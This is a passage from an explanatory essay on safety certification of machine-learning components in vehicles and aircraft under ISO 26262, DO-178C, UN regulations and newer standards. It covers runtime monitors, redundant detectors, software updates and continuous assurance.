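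Whether the split into D(D) and QM(D) works for machine learning depends on the hazard. An emergency braking system can cause harm by braking when nobody is in the car's path. Engineers can add a conventional limiter that caps how hard and how long the car brakes. If the cap makes false braking harmless, the limiter can be developed to ASIL D and the network to QM.

The system can also cause harm by missing a pedestrian. For this hazard, the ASIL D part would have to detect pedestrians reliably without the network, and engineers who had such a part wouldn't need the network for safety. Engineers could instead use two learned detectors at B(D), but each would still have to meet ASIL B, and trained models are difficult to specify and verify. *Safety design concepts* adds that measures against systematic failures in each detector may have to match the original ASIL D.

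Some engineers who helped develop ISO 26262 warn in *ASIL Decomposition* (2013) that companies have applied the method in ways that don't fully match its intent. Decomposition addresses systematic failures, such as design mistakes. It doesn't lower the ASIL for random hardware failures, so two B(D) parts don't qualify for the looser hardware limit for ASIL B.

### Independence and freedom from interference

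If the two parts aren't sufficiently independent, both keep the original ASIL, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). Engineers have to rule out cascading failures, in which one part makes the other fail, as when a neural network takes so much processor time that the brake controller misses its deadline. They also have to rule out common-cause failures, in which a single event, such as a power cut, disables both parts.

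Freedom from interference means the absence of cascading failures that could violate a safety requirement. exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains that it is weaker than independence because it doesn't rule out failures with a common cause. Engineers need it whenever software of different ASILs runs together. Without it, according to the *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, the whole program is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy element. Developers can prevent interference, for example by giving each program its own protected memory, or detect it and limit the consequences.

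*How AI impacts the qualification of safety-critical automotive software*, an article by the vendor LDRA, recommends isolating learned algorithms in their own elements and checking their output. Manufacturers can buy platforms for this purpose. In January 2025, Nvidia announced that its in-car operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conformed to ASIL D, though the certificate had not yet been released. Such a certificate covers only the operating system, not the networks that run on it.

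These checks catch a network that crashes, responds late or reports a pedestrian moving at 300 km/h, but they can't catch one that reports a clear road when somebody is standing there, as long as the output arrives on time and in the correct format.

### A flight controller inside a computed envelope

A run-time monitor can also watch the learned component in operation and hand control to a simpler backup controller when the system is about to break a safety limit. *GURU* (2026) traces this design, known as the Simplex architecture, to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, and notes its later use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again, so it doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does.

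Suppose a learned controller flies a small aircraft that must stay above a fixed height. The backup controller can stop a descent with an upward acceleration *a*. The aircraft is descending at speed *v*, and the monitor and switch take *τ* seconds to act. In the worst case, the learned controller steepens the descent during that delay, also with acceleration *a*. To stay above the minimum, the aircraft needs a margin of at least

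*h* = *vτ* + ½*aτ*² + (*v* + *aτ*)² / 2*a*

The first two terms are the height lost during the delay, and the last is the height lost while the backup stops the descent. For a descent at 20 m/s, with an acceleration of 5 m/s² and a delay of half a second, the margin is about 61 metres. The monitor repeats the calculation many times a second and switches to the backup before the aircraft uses up the margin.

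This design suits both standards well. The monitor, the switch and the backup are short conventional programs with precise requirements, so engineers can develop them to Level A and test them against known physics without having to explain the network's weights. Even if the network issued random commands, the aircraft would stay above the minimum height, although it couldn't be used for transport.

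The protection covers only hazards that engineers included in the calculation, and it depends on their assumptions. If ice on the wings reduces the available acceleration, 61 metres may be too little. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out in safety-case templates for Britain's defence laboratory that a monitor can fail together with the component it checks if both rely on similar input data. A false height reading, for example, could cause both controllers to respond wrongly. Engineers also have to set the threshold carefully, because a monitor that intervenes too readily makes the learned controller less effective and may disturb the rest of the system.

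Engineers can also correct a command instead of switching controllers. Control barrier functions calculate the smallest change to a command that keeps the aircraft within its limits. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) is about their use on VISTA, a US Air Force research F-16.

### What a monitor can know about pedestrians

The flight monitor gets height and speed from instruments. But a monitor meant to catch missed pedestrians has to detect pedestrians itself, which is the problem engineers used a learned component to solve.

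Bloomfield and colleagues describe several indirect checks. An environment guard detects conditions in which the network is known to perform badly. On a drone, this may be just a light sensor that detects darkness. A health guard monitors the inside of the network for signs of trouble, or alters the image slightly and checks whether the output changes. A behaviour guard checks whether the output breaks a known limit. These checks can identify situations in which the network is less trustworthy, but a network can still miss a pedestrian in good light and give the same wrong output every time.

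The network's output is easier to check for traffic lights than for pedestrians, because a map can show where the lights are but not where pedestrians will be. A car with an accurate map can slow down if the network doesn't detect a light where the map shows one. The map also helps with false detections. Sifakis and Harel recount that an autopilot reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light.

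A second learned model can be used to detect the first one's mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the detector's internal signals with those of a large general-purpose vision model and rejects images on which the two don't match. On a standard photo dataset, the detector found 64.3% of the people overall and 84.5% of those in the images the monitor accepted. The monitor was set to a false-positive rate of 5%, which at ten images a second would mean a false alarm about every two seconds.

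This is a substantial improvement, but the detector still missed more than 15% of the people in accepted images. The monitor is also a trained model, so it can't provide the conventional, fully specified safeguard that an assessor needs for a D(D) part. Bloomfield and colleagues kept machine learning out of their guards because it might make the guards' behaviour unverifiable. Some monitors rely on a network's own estimate of its uncertainty, but according to *GURU*, these estimates get worse when the input differs from the training data, which is when an independent check matters most.

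The best conventional alternative is a monitor that brakes for any solid object in the car's path. It can use radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. In the Tempe crash, a monitor that ignored the software's changing classifications of the pedestrian might have started braking much earlier.

Such a monitor would still react too late to some people. At 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² after a half-second delay needs about 19 metres to stop. If somebody steps off the kerb 10 metres ahead, the path is clear until the car can no longer stop in time. To slow down beforehand, the car has to recognise that the object on the pavement is a person who might step out. The monitor can therefore handle avoiding objects already in the road, but safety still depends partly on the learned detector.

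### Two detectors that fail together

Developers can instead install two learned detectors and brake if either one reports a pedestrian. If each misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But the car will also brake for either detector's false alarms, so it will stop unnecessarily more often. The Level C sign reader acted only when its two networks agreed, which made false alarms less likely but missed signs more likely.

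Redundant networks are hard to make independent. Two copies of the same network make the same mistake on the same image, so the second copy can't catch it. *GURU* reports that in nuclear power stations, the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by every identical copy, and that engineers respond by using different designs. But even different networks can fail together if they share an input. In an example from Radlak and colleagues, two networks use the same camera, so a fault in that camera can make both fail.

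Suppose two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and glare from a low sun hides one pedestrian in 10,000 from both. Glare then causes only a tenth of each detector's misses, but both detectors miss the same pedestrian in at least one case in 10,000, a hundred times the one in a million that independence would predict.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, express this through the correlation *ρ* between the two detectors' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the detectors always fail together. If each misses a share *p*, the share that both miss is

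*ρp*(1 − *p*) + *p*²

| Correlation | Pedestrians missed by both, if each detector misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.57 | 1 in 1,750 |
| 0.74 | 1 in 1,350 |

The last two correlations are the lowest and highest that Gottschalk and colleagues measured when they trained pairs of simple networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. They varied whether the two networks had the same training images, designs and starting weights. Different designs and starting weights barely changed the correlation. Separate training images reduced it from 0.71 to about 0.58 for letters and from about 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs, but also made the networks less accurate.

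The researchers could train networks to make uncorrelated errors, but this too made the individual networks worse. They got better results by showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, which crudely imitates using different sensors, but the errors were still far from independent. They call the results preliminary and say the findings don't apply directly to cameras, radar and lidar. Their letter and photograph networks were also wrong on 9% to 34% of images, so the table is only an illustration when it applies these correlations to a detector that misses one pedestrian in 1,000.

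Road detectors that use different sensors may well do better, since darkness affects a camera but not a lidar. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) looks for weaknesses by studying the objects on which camera and lidar detectors disagree. But if both detectors miss a pedestrian, they don't disagree, so engineers need another record of who was there.

Redundancy appeals to developers partly because it could shorten testing. To show with 95% confidence that both detectors together miss no more than one pedestrian in a million, engineers need about 3 million encounters without a joint miss. If they could assume that the detectors fail independently, they would need only about 3,700 encounters for each. But Gottschalk and colleagues show that confirming independence takes nearly as much testing as assuming it would save. Engineers need about 2.7 million encounters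 to establish that the correlation is no higher than about 0.001, even if the true correlation is zero.

The researchers also estimated how many labelled images it would take to show that a car's perception is safe enough for German roads. On their most favourable assumptions, a single system needs 1.5 trillion images and an independent pair needs 52 million, but a pair with a correlation of 0.01 needs 37 billion. A second detector can still make the car safer, but an assessor shouldn't multiply the two miss rates without evidence of how often both detectors miss together.

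### Adaptive control and hybrid design

Sifakis's proposals use the same basic idea. In his 2018 paper, he suggests an adaptive controller to replace the human who used to deal with unexpected situations. The controller has three functions. Objective management uses a predictive model of the system to choose the best objective for the current state, planning determines how to achieve it, and learning updates the controller's knowledge from its observations. In a car, the controller might detect that the brakes are responding slowly, choose a lower speed as its objective and plan a gentle deceleration.

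The controller can only avoid hazards that appear in its model of the road. If that model comes from a detector that has missed a pedestrian, the controller will plan as if the pedestrian weren't there. The controller's learning function also changes the estimates behind its decisions while the car is in use, so engineers can't test in advance every state it will reach.

The hybrid design that Sifakis and Harel proposed in 2022 separates these problems more clearly. It uses neural networks for perception and conventional, model-based software for decisions. The decision software has separate layers for short-term goals such as avoiding a collision, manoeuvres such as overtaking, and the whole journey. Sifakis and Harel consider short-term goals the easiest to state mathematically, and control theory already provides methods for achieving them.

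In what Sifakis and Harel call "relative verification", engineers verify the conventional parts on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. They could prove, for example, that the car never hits a pedestrian whose position and movement it has measured accurately, but the proof wouldn't cover a pedestrian the detector misses. Someone must still define correctness for the learned parts, and Sifakis and Harel expect that definition to be probabilistic.

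For dangers that engineers can't list in advance, Sifakis and Harel recommend adding a trusted monitor, a switch and a trusted backup system to the untrusted one. They cite a catalogue of 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles and consider it impractical to build a separate safeguard for each, so the monitor checks a small set of essential properties. If one is violated, the backup takes over until the untrusted system has recovered. The monitor must detect the violation early enough for the backup to act, which requires a thorough analysis of how the vehicle moves. They expect this to need considerable further research.

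This design weakens Sifakis's earlier claim that the standards can't apply to autonomous systems. An assessor could apply DO-178C almost unchanged to the trusted parts of a learned flight controller with a computed envelope. But in a car, the trusted parts depend on perception, and the standards' methods don't provide enough evidence that perception is reliable.

Nvidia's commercial software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses a similar arrangement. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said an evaluator lets the end-to-end model drive when its confidence in the model is high and otherwise gives control to the conventional system. This can protect against a poor decision by the model if the evaluator detects it. If both systems miss a pedestrian, the evaluator may not switch. The driver remains responsible, so the design still includes human fallback.

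### Stopping a car and landing an aircraft

Without a human to take over, the backup has to bring the vehicle to a safe state. A car can usually do this within seconds by stopping. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest an "eyes closed" strategy for a car that has lost all its sensors, in which it slows to a stop while keeping a safe distance from where other vehicles could be. Engineers can calculate those possible positions from the vehicles' last known positions and assumptions about how fast they can move, much as they calculate the flight envelope.

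Stopping isn't always safe, and moving to a better place to stop requires perception. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which hit her and stopped. Because the software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect where she was, the car tried to pull over to reduce the risk. It dragged her about six metres, which made her injuries worse.

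A stop that is safe for one car can also block traffic when many cars stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they still sometimes fell back on remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut affected every car at once, so requests rose sharply, replies took longer, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

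An aeroplane has to keep flying until it reaches a runway. If that takes an hour, its backup has to work 360 times as long as one that stops a car in ten seconds. The backup must also navigate, avoid high ground, judge the wind and land, so it can't be as simple as a controller that only stops a descent. A small multirotor drone has an easier task because it may be able to land almost anywhere.

Conventional technology can already land some aeroplanes without a pilot. On the day of the San Francisco power cut, a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Garmin's Autoland system took control automatically. The two pilots were conscious but left the system on, and it landed the aircraft near Denver. Garmin called this the first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency, more than five years after the FAA first approved it. Autoland finds the runway using satellite navigation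 and a stored database, so it doesn't have to recognise one in a camera image. It announces by radio what it will do and relies on air traffic controllers and other pilots to keep the runway clear. They would find this much harder if a shared fault made many aircraft land at once.

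## Keeping the approval valid when the software changes

An assessor's acceptance of a learned component, along with any monitors and backups around it, covers one version of the software. Developers expect to replace that version often, because every pedestrian the network misses can become a new training image. Neither ISO 26262 nor DO-178B bans changes after a product is sold, though Sifakis believes that the standards for critical systems "do not allow any modification of a product after commercialization" and so conflict with frequent updates.

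### How the standards handle changes

DO-178B and DO-178C cover changes to software that an authority has already approved. Developers start with a change impact analysis to find which requirements, code and tests the change affects. They follow the traceability links from the changed lines, look for other parts that use the same data, and check that the program still runs within its time and memory limits. They repeat the verification for everything affected and keep the earlier results for the rest. For example, if they correct the way a cockpit display formats the date, they don't have to retest an engine warning that is properly isolated from it.

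DO-178B lets airlines change some software without further approval from the authority. During the original approval, the developer defines the permitted changes and must show that they cannot affect the protected software or reduce safety. For example, airlines can use this to choose which data an aircraft reports to their maintenance staff.

The rules for aircraft designs also allow changes. In the United States, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability and operation. Any other change is major and needs FAA approval, but only a very extensive one needs a new type certificate. For the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service, the FAA ordered airlines in November 2020 to install revised flight-control software that compared two sensors instead of relying on one.

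Sifakis's example of aircraft makers who stockpile microprocessors is better evidence that changes are expensive. A developer who switches to a new processor has to repeat much of the testing, so buying decades' worth of the old one can be cheaper.

Part 8 of ISO 26262 covers change management. Someone submits a request that describes the change and the reason for it, and engineers analyse how the change would affect safety and the existing documents. An authorised person then accepts, rejects or postpones the request. If the change goes ahead, the engineers update the affected documents and verify the result.

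Sifakis is right that both standards expect the evidence for each version before that version enters service. A company may therefore update its cars every month only if it can finish the analysis and re-verification that often. His criticism of Tesla would be justified if Tesla skipped that work, but monthly updates alone don't show that it did.

### UN Regulation 156

Many countries also regulate vehicle software updates by law. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* came into force in January 2021, but it doesn't apply in the United States. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, names ISO 24089 as the closest technical standard, so a developer who follows only ISO 26262 may not have covered everything the regulation requires.

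A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check and record updates. The certificate lasts at most three years before it needs an extension, according to slides by the engineering company Intecs Solutions (2021). The software company itemis notes that the regulation covers updates installed in a workshop as well as those sent over the air.

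For each update, the manufacturer has to determine whether:

- entries in the approval documents need to change
- existing test results no longer cover the modified vehicle
- changes to the vehicle's functions affect its type approval

For each update, the manufacturer must record the purpose, the systems the update may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval, and confirmation that the update passed verification and validation. An identification number links the software on the car to the relevant approval. If the update affects the approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval.

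Updating cars that already have owners raises a further legal problem. In slides for the carmaker Stellantis, Zastrow (2021) distinguishes type-approval law from the national laws on registration and operating permits, and calls for countries to harmonise those laws so that manufacturers can send updates that affect approval to registered cars. In May 2026, the UN group responsible for the regulation was reviewing proposals on the continued validity of approvals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

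The regulation is thus written for vehicles that will change after sale, which directly contradicts Sifakis's claim. But the regulation's question about test results is hard to answer for a learned component. If the developer retrains a pedestrian detector, the old results are for a network no longer in the car. An authority can repeat the official braking tests, but these use a small number of staged encounters, and a new version could pass them all while missing more people in wheelchairs than the old one did.

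### Retraining, learning in service and changed surroundings

Whether the standards can cope depends on what changes and when.

| Situation | What happens to the software | What the standards provide |
|---|---|---|
| The developer replaces a frozen model with a retrained one | It changes once, before release | Change impact analysis and re-verification, though the analysis can't narrow down the tests |
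| The model keeps learning in service | It changes continuously, after release | No workable method, because there is no fixed version to verify |
| The surroundings change around a frozen model | It stays the same | Little in DO-178; field monitoring in ISO 26262 |

Both standards rely on engineers knowing exactly which version they tested. If each of 1,000 cars adjusts its own weights as it drives, the fleet soon contains 1,000 different versions that nobody has tested. The cars may also learn to repeat their mistakes. A network that misses a pedestrian has no record of the mistake unless another sensor or a person supplies one, and it could even train on that scene as a correct example of an empty road.

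Aviation authorities therefore treat learning in service separately. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls for different assurance methods for "learned" AI, which stays under the designer's direct control, and "learning" AI, which adapts in operation. Urban Air Mobility News reports the agency as saying that engineers can provide the assurance for learned AI during design and validation. Learning AI may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety and may need new regulations, according to the passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

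Europe is more restrictive for now. The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning covers only models that are "frozen" at approval. The agency kept that limit in its November 2025 regulatory proposal. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying that the framework prevents "adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

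A developer could argue for an exception when a verified backup keeps the aircraft within its limits no matter how the network's weights change. Airlines are allowed to modify some software themselves for a similar reason. The argument doesn't work for a pedestrian detector, because no conventional component can fully correct its mistakes.

A frozen model can also become less safe after approval, even if its software never changes. Suppose a detector misses 5% of ordinary pedestrians and 30% of people on electric scooters, which were rare when the developer collected the training images. If scooter riders later make up 10% of the people it encounters, its overall miss rate rises to 7.5%. That would exceed the 7% limit in the requirements for SMIRK, the simulated braking system.

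Conventional equipment has the same problem. When American telephone companies prepared to switch on new 5G transmitters near airports in January 2022, the FAA feared the signals could interfere with the radio altimeters that measure an aircraft's height. It restricted landings in poor visibility for affected aircraft, and airlines later fitted filters or new altimeters. The FAA and airlines could respond because they knew in advance when and where the signals would change. Makers of pedestrian detectors get no such notice when a new type of scooter becomes popular, so they need to monitor what their cars encounter. EASA wants developers to define a component's operating conditions precisely enough to check incoming data against them during operation, and to record data for continuous safety monitoring.

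### Retraining on 2% more data

Suppose a developer trains a pedestrian detector on a million images and then learns that it often misses people in wheelchairs. The developer adds 20,000 images of wheelchair users and retrains the network. The program that runs the network stays the same, so a comparison of source code finds no changes, even though every weight may have changed.

Engineers can't tell from either comparison which pedestrians the new network will treat differently, and they can't trace requirements to individual weights. The developer could freeze most of the network and retrain only the last layer, but that layer affects every output. Engineers therefore have to assume that the update could change any detection.

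Some of the earlier evidence survives all the same.

| Evidence | What engineers do after retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis, safety goals and requirements | Keep them if the function and operating conditions are the same |
| Tests of the program that performs the calculations | Keep them if the program and the network's layout are the same |
| Proofs about a conventional limiter or backup | Keep them if they assume nothing about the network |
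| Speed and memory use | Check briefly, since the number of calculations is the same |
| Checks on the training data | Check the new images and their labels, and make sure none is also in the test set |
| Accuracy, overall and for each group and condition | Repeat in full |
| Proofs and tests of the network's robustness | Repeat, because they apply to particular weights |
| Accuracy on the vehicle's own computer | Repeat after converting the new model |
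| Braking tests, including errors in consecutive images | Repeat, because errors may come in longer runs |
| Monitors that use the network's internal signals | Recalibrate and test again |
| How often two detectors miss the same person | Measure again |

The work needed to update a neural network depends largely on the design of the rest of the system. If a conventional part guarantees safety, the evidence for that part remains valid when the network changes, but the developer has to repeat most of the original approval work if safety depends on the network's accuracy.

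Regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken something that used to work, can make this cheaper. Engineers run the old and new networks on the same recorded drives and compare their answers. The new network can miss a pedestrian only if the old one missed that person too, or if the old one found the person and the new one doesn't. If *m* is the old miss rate and *d* is the share of all pedestrians that only the new network misses, then

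new miss rate ≤ *m* + *d*

Evidence about the old version therefore still counts if the engineers can show that *d* is small. They also need fewer labels, because they only have to examine the cases where the two networks disagree.

Suppose the recordings contain 100,000 pedestrians and the old network missed 5,000 of them. The new network finds 600 of those but misses 400 that the old one found, so it misses 4,800 in total. Annotators have to check the 1,000 pedestrians on which the networks disagree instead of all 100,000. Chance is a poor explanation for the improvement, because two equally good networks would split the disagreements about 500 to 500, give or take about 30.

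But the 400 new misses also matter. If they are scattered among distant people, the update is probably worth releasing. If 300 of them are children close to the car, the developer has corrected one dangerous fault and introduced another, even though the overall miss rate has fallen. Neither standard sets a limit on new misses, but a sensible release rule would limit them separately for each group and distance. To show with 95% confidence that the new network misses fewer than one in 1,000 of the nearby children the old one detected, engineers need recordings of about 3,000 such children, and the new network must detect them all.

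This comparison reduces the labelling but still requires a lot of data on rare failures. Each release also needs some new recordings to keep the test independent. Recordings can't show how the car's behaviour changes what happens next. If the new version brakes earlier, the pedestrian and the driver behind may react differently.

Updates also make statistics from real roads harder to interpret. Waymo accumulated its 271 million driverless miles with successive software versions. Anyone who applies the whole record to the latest version assumes that no update has made the cars significantly worse.

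### Run-time certification

If developers can't settle every safety question before release, they can keep checking the safety case while the system operates. John Rushby of SRI International proposed this in 2008 under the name "runtime certification". Runtime certification checks whether the reasons for trusting a component still hold, whereas a safety monitor checks whether the system stays within a safety limit.

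*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) explains an advantage of leaving some checks until a system is running. During development, engineers have to consider every combination of conditions that might occur. At runtime, many of those conditions are known, so there are far fewer possibilities to check. Some properties, such as a computer's response time, are also easier to measure than to predict. The paper includes safety among these properties, but safety is often harder to measure than response time, because a car can't count the pedestrians it failed to notice.

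*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed recent design. Its safety case is a diagram of claims and evidence, with monitors attached to the claims that depend on operating conditions. One kind of monitor checks assumptions about sensor data or the control system. For a pedestrian detector, it might check that the camera delivers ten images a second and that the light stays above a certain level. If an assumption fails, the software marks the corresponding claim as reopened and attaches the log.

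Another kind of monitor tracks a confidence score for a claim and reopens the claim if the score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. Engineers then gather logs, incident reports and any software changes, and classify each claim as valid, invalid or uncertain. They choose a new proof, a simulation or a manual review to repair each doubtful claim, starting with those that matter most for safety or are easiest to check. Software can handle minor claims, while people decide the important ones.

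So far, the team has built only the part of its method used before release. Its example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. The team verified models of this behaviour with two formal tools. It also wrote software that automatically rebuilds part of the safety case when the requirements or results in one of those tools change, but engineers must still link results from the other tool by hand. The robot's controller is a conventional one with three modes, so the example doesn't show that the method works for a trained network.

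In *ACCESS*, Wei, Foster and colleagues (2024) demonstrated automatic change impact analysis for the safety case of an autonomous underwater vehicle. Their software links each claim to the design documents and proofs behind it, so engineers can see which claims to review when one of those documents changes. They also built a prototype that evaluates the safety case using operational data. The approach could save a lot of clerical work after a model is retrained, but it can't predict which pedestrians the retrained model will miss.

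*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that developers keep a versioned specification of what each learned component assumes and what it should deliver, and revise it as the model, data and operating conditions change. The paper is a research agenda and lists certification over a system's whole life as an open problem.

### When to withdraw an approval, and who decides

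A company can use fleet data to set a numerical trigger for investigating frequent, visible failures. Suppose the approval assumes one false emergency stop per million kilometres and the fleet drives 10 million kilometres a month, so the company expects about ten false stops. If it investigates whenever it counts 16 or more, it will investigate about one month in 20 even if the rate hasn't changed. If an update has doubled the true rate, the company has an 84% chance of noticing in the first month.

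The same method is far too slow for deaths, because a fleet of that size might have fewer than one a year even if it drove no better than people. The company has to watch for earlier signs, such as hard braking near pedestrians or growing disagreement between the camera and the radar, and it needs evidence that these signs are related to serious crashes.

Reopening a claim in a safety case doesn't by itself withdraw a legal approval. The car can keep a feature switched off when a monitored assumption fails, and the manufacturer can suspend the whole fleet. The authority can withdraw permission, but it usually depends on the company for the data. Three weeks after the Cruise crash in San Francisco, California suspended the company's driverless permits. The regulator said Cruise had withheld part of the video, and the company later admitted it had given federal investigators a false report.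 Continuous monitoring can support an approval only if the authority has direct access to the results or an independent party checks them.

### The risk to the public

Monitoring in service detects a fault only after the public has been exposed to it. In the example of false emergency stops, a doubled rate means about ten extra stops in the month before the company acts, and the drivers behind those cars never agreed to take part in a test. An update may also fail to correct the fault it was meant to fix. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars were still illegally passing stopped school buses after the company had changed its software to prevent this.

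Developers can learn from a new version without giving it control of the car by running it in "shadow mode", where it processes live sensor data alongside the approved version but can't steer or brake. This finds new misses without exposing anyone to them, although it can't show how other people would respond to the new version's driving. The FAA suggests gaining early experience in experimental aircraft and small drones, according to Urban Air Mobility News. This keeps the first trials away from airline passengers.

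A company can also release an update to a few cars first. Suppose a defect causes one crash per million kilometres, and the company takes a week to withdraw a bad update. A fleet that drives 10 million kilometres a week would have about ten such crashes before the withdrawal, while a trial on 1% of the cars would probably have none. But a trial that small would take ten weeks on average to produce even one crash, so a first week without a crash is almost no evidence that the defect is absent. A staged release limits the harm from a bad update but doesn't replace the safety evidence needed before release.

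Delaying an update also prolongs the danger from any known fault in the version on the road. The people in wheelchairs whom the old detector misses remain at risk until the developer replaces it. An authority could reasonably accept a faster release when the new version corrects a serious fault, the comparison with the old version finds few new misses, and a conventional backup limits the damage. It has much less reason to accept one for an update that only makes the ride smoother.

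## Gaining approval with the newer standards and rules

ISO 26262 and DO-178C give little guidance on training data, failures that occur when nothing is broken, or vehicles without a driver. For years, committees and regulators have been writing documents to fill these gaps. As of October 2026, about ten of these documents matter to an applicant, but several are still drafts and most are voluntary.

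### Standards that supplement ISO 26262

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with functional insufficiencies, which it attributes either to an inadequate specification or to parts that perform too poorly to meet it. For example, a specification is inadequate if it omits how a car should treat a person on an electric scooter. Even when the specification covers this, the network may perform too poorly to meet it by missing scooter riders at dusk.

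Engineers who follow this standard look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun, that turn an insufficiency into a dangerous manoeuvre. They classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. For the known hazardous scenarios, they improve the design or restrict the operating conditions until the remaining risk is acceptable. They then have to argue, usually with evidence from long test drives and randomised simulation, that few hazardous scenarios remain undiscovered. But a scenario that occurs once in 10 million kilometres has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million kilometres of test driving.

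The 2022 edition of the standard is still current, and a second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026). The draft covers automation from Level 1 to Level 5, foreseeable misuse, and remote staff whose advice can affect the car's decisions. It excludes airbags because engineers already have trusted ways to verify them, although an airbag that deploys when the car hits a pothole also has a functional insufficiency.

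ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance for the learned component itself. It covers the danger from an AI element's "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors. An output insufficiency occurs, for example, when a network on working hardware misses a pedestrian. ISO's summary of the draft lists the evidence a developer needs: safety requirements, the quality and completeness of the data, safeguards in the architecture, verification, and an argument that ties these together. The document concentrates on machine learning but doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. The developer of a pedestrian detector therefore still has to work out an acceptable miss rate.

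A publicly available specification ranks below a full international standard, and ISO has already marked this one for revision. According to ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026), ISO registered the first part of a full ISO 8800 series on 7 October 2026, and that part will define the terms for the others.

UL 4600 addresses the absence of a human driver. The American safety organisation UL published it in 2020 and issued a third edition in 2023. Koopman, who described the implicit controllability pitfall, led the original drafting. The standard requires a safety case for the whole autonomous vehicle, an independent assessment, and answers to long lists of questions about things developers tend to forget, including the jobs a human driver used to do. It sets no numerical safety limit and prescribes no specific tests.

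ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), is a technical specification for complete Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems. It covers their design, verification and validation, and what the manufacturer does after release. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, seven months after publishing it.

ISO 26262 itself will change more slowly. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, UL Solutions (2024) listed artificial intelligence among the subjects that a third edition needed to cover, and expected no release before 2027. ISO (2026) listed Part 1, on vocabulary, and Part 7, on production and service, as working drafts. Omnex (2026), a training company, expects a second draft in late 2026 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. The drafts exempt systems already in production or development when the new edition appears, so a car programme that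 starts in 2027 could stay with the 2018 edition.

Like ISO 26262, the newer standards are voluntary, but car makers often write them into supplier contracts, so suppliers may have little choice but to follow them.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), bringing governments close to a binding rule for driverless cars. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer will have to run a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and controlling risks, and present a safety case showing that its driving system poses no unreasonable risk. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts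 global safety framework for automated driving systems* adds that the manufacturer must support this with credible simulation, track tests and real-world tests, and monitor the vehicles after release.

The United Nations (2026) still called Regulation 185 a draft in a notice dated 30 July 2026, although headlines had already announced its adoption. The regulation will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of the countries in the agreement object within six months, so no manufacturer can hold an approval under it before the end of January 2027.

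The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The forum also passed a parallel global technical regulation, and GlobalAutoRegs lists the draft. That text matters for countries such as the United States and China, which don't belong to the agreement behind Regulation 185 and would have to write the rules into their own law. The FIA represents motoring clubs, whose members will share the road with these vehicles. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* welcomes both texts but describes them as the start of an evolving framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

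### Standards and guidance for aircraft

In aviation, SAE International and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first product was a gap analysis, AIR6988, because, as SAE International explains, the committee had to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" before it could write a new one. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) classes AIR6988 as an information report, so it places no duties on an applicant. The standards bodies largely agree with Sifakis about learned components, although they attribute the problem to how developers build them rather than to autonomy itself.

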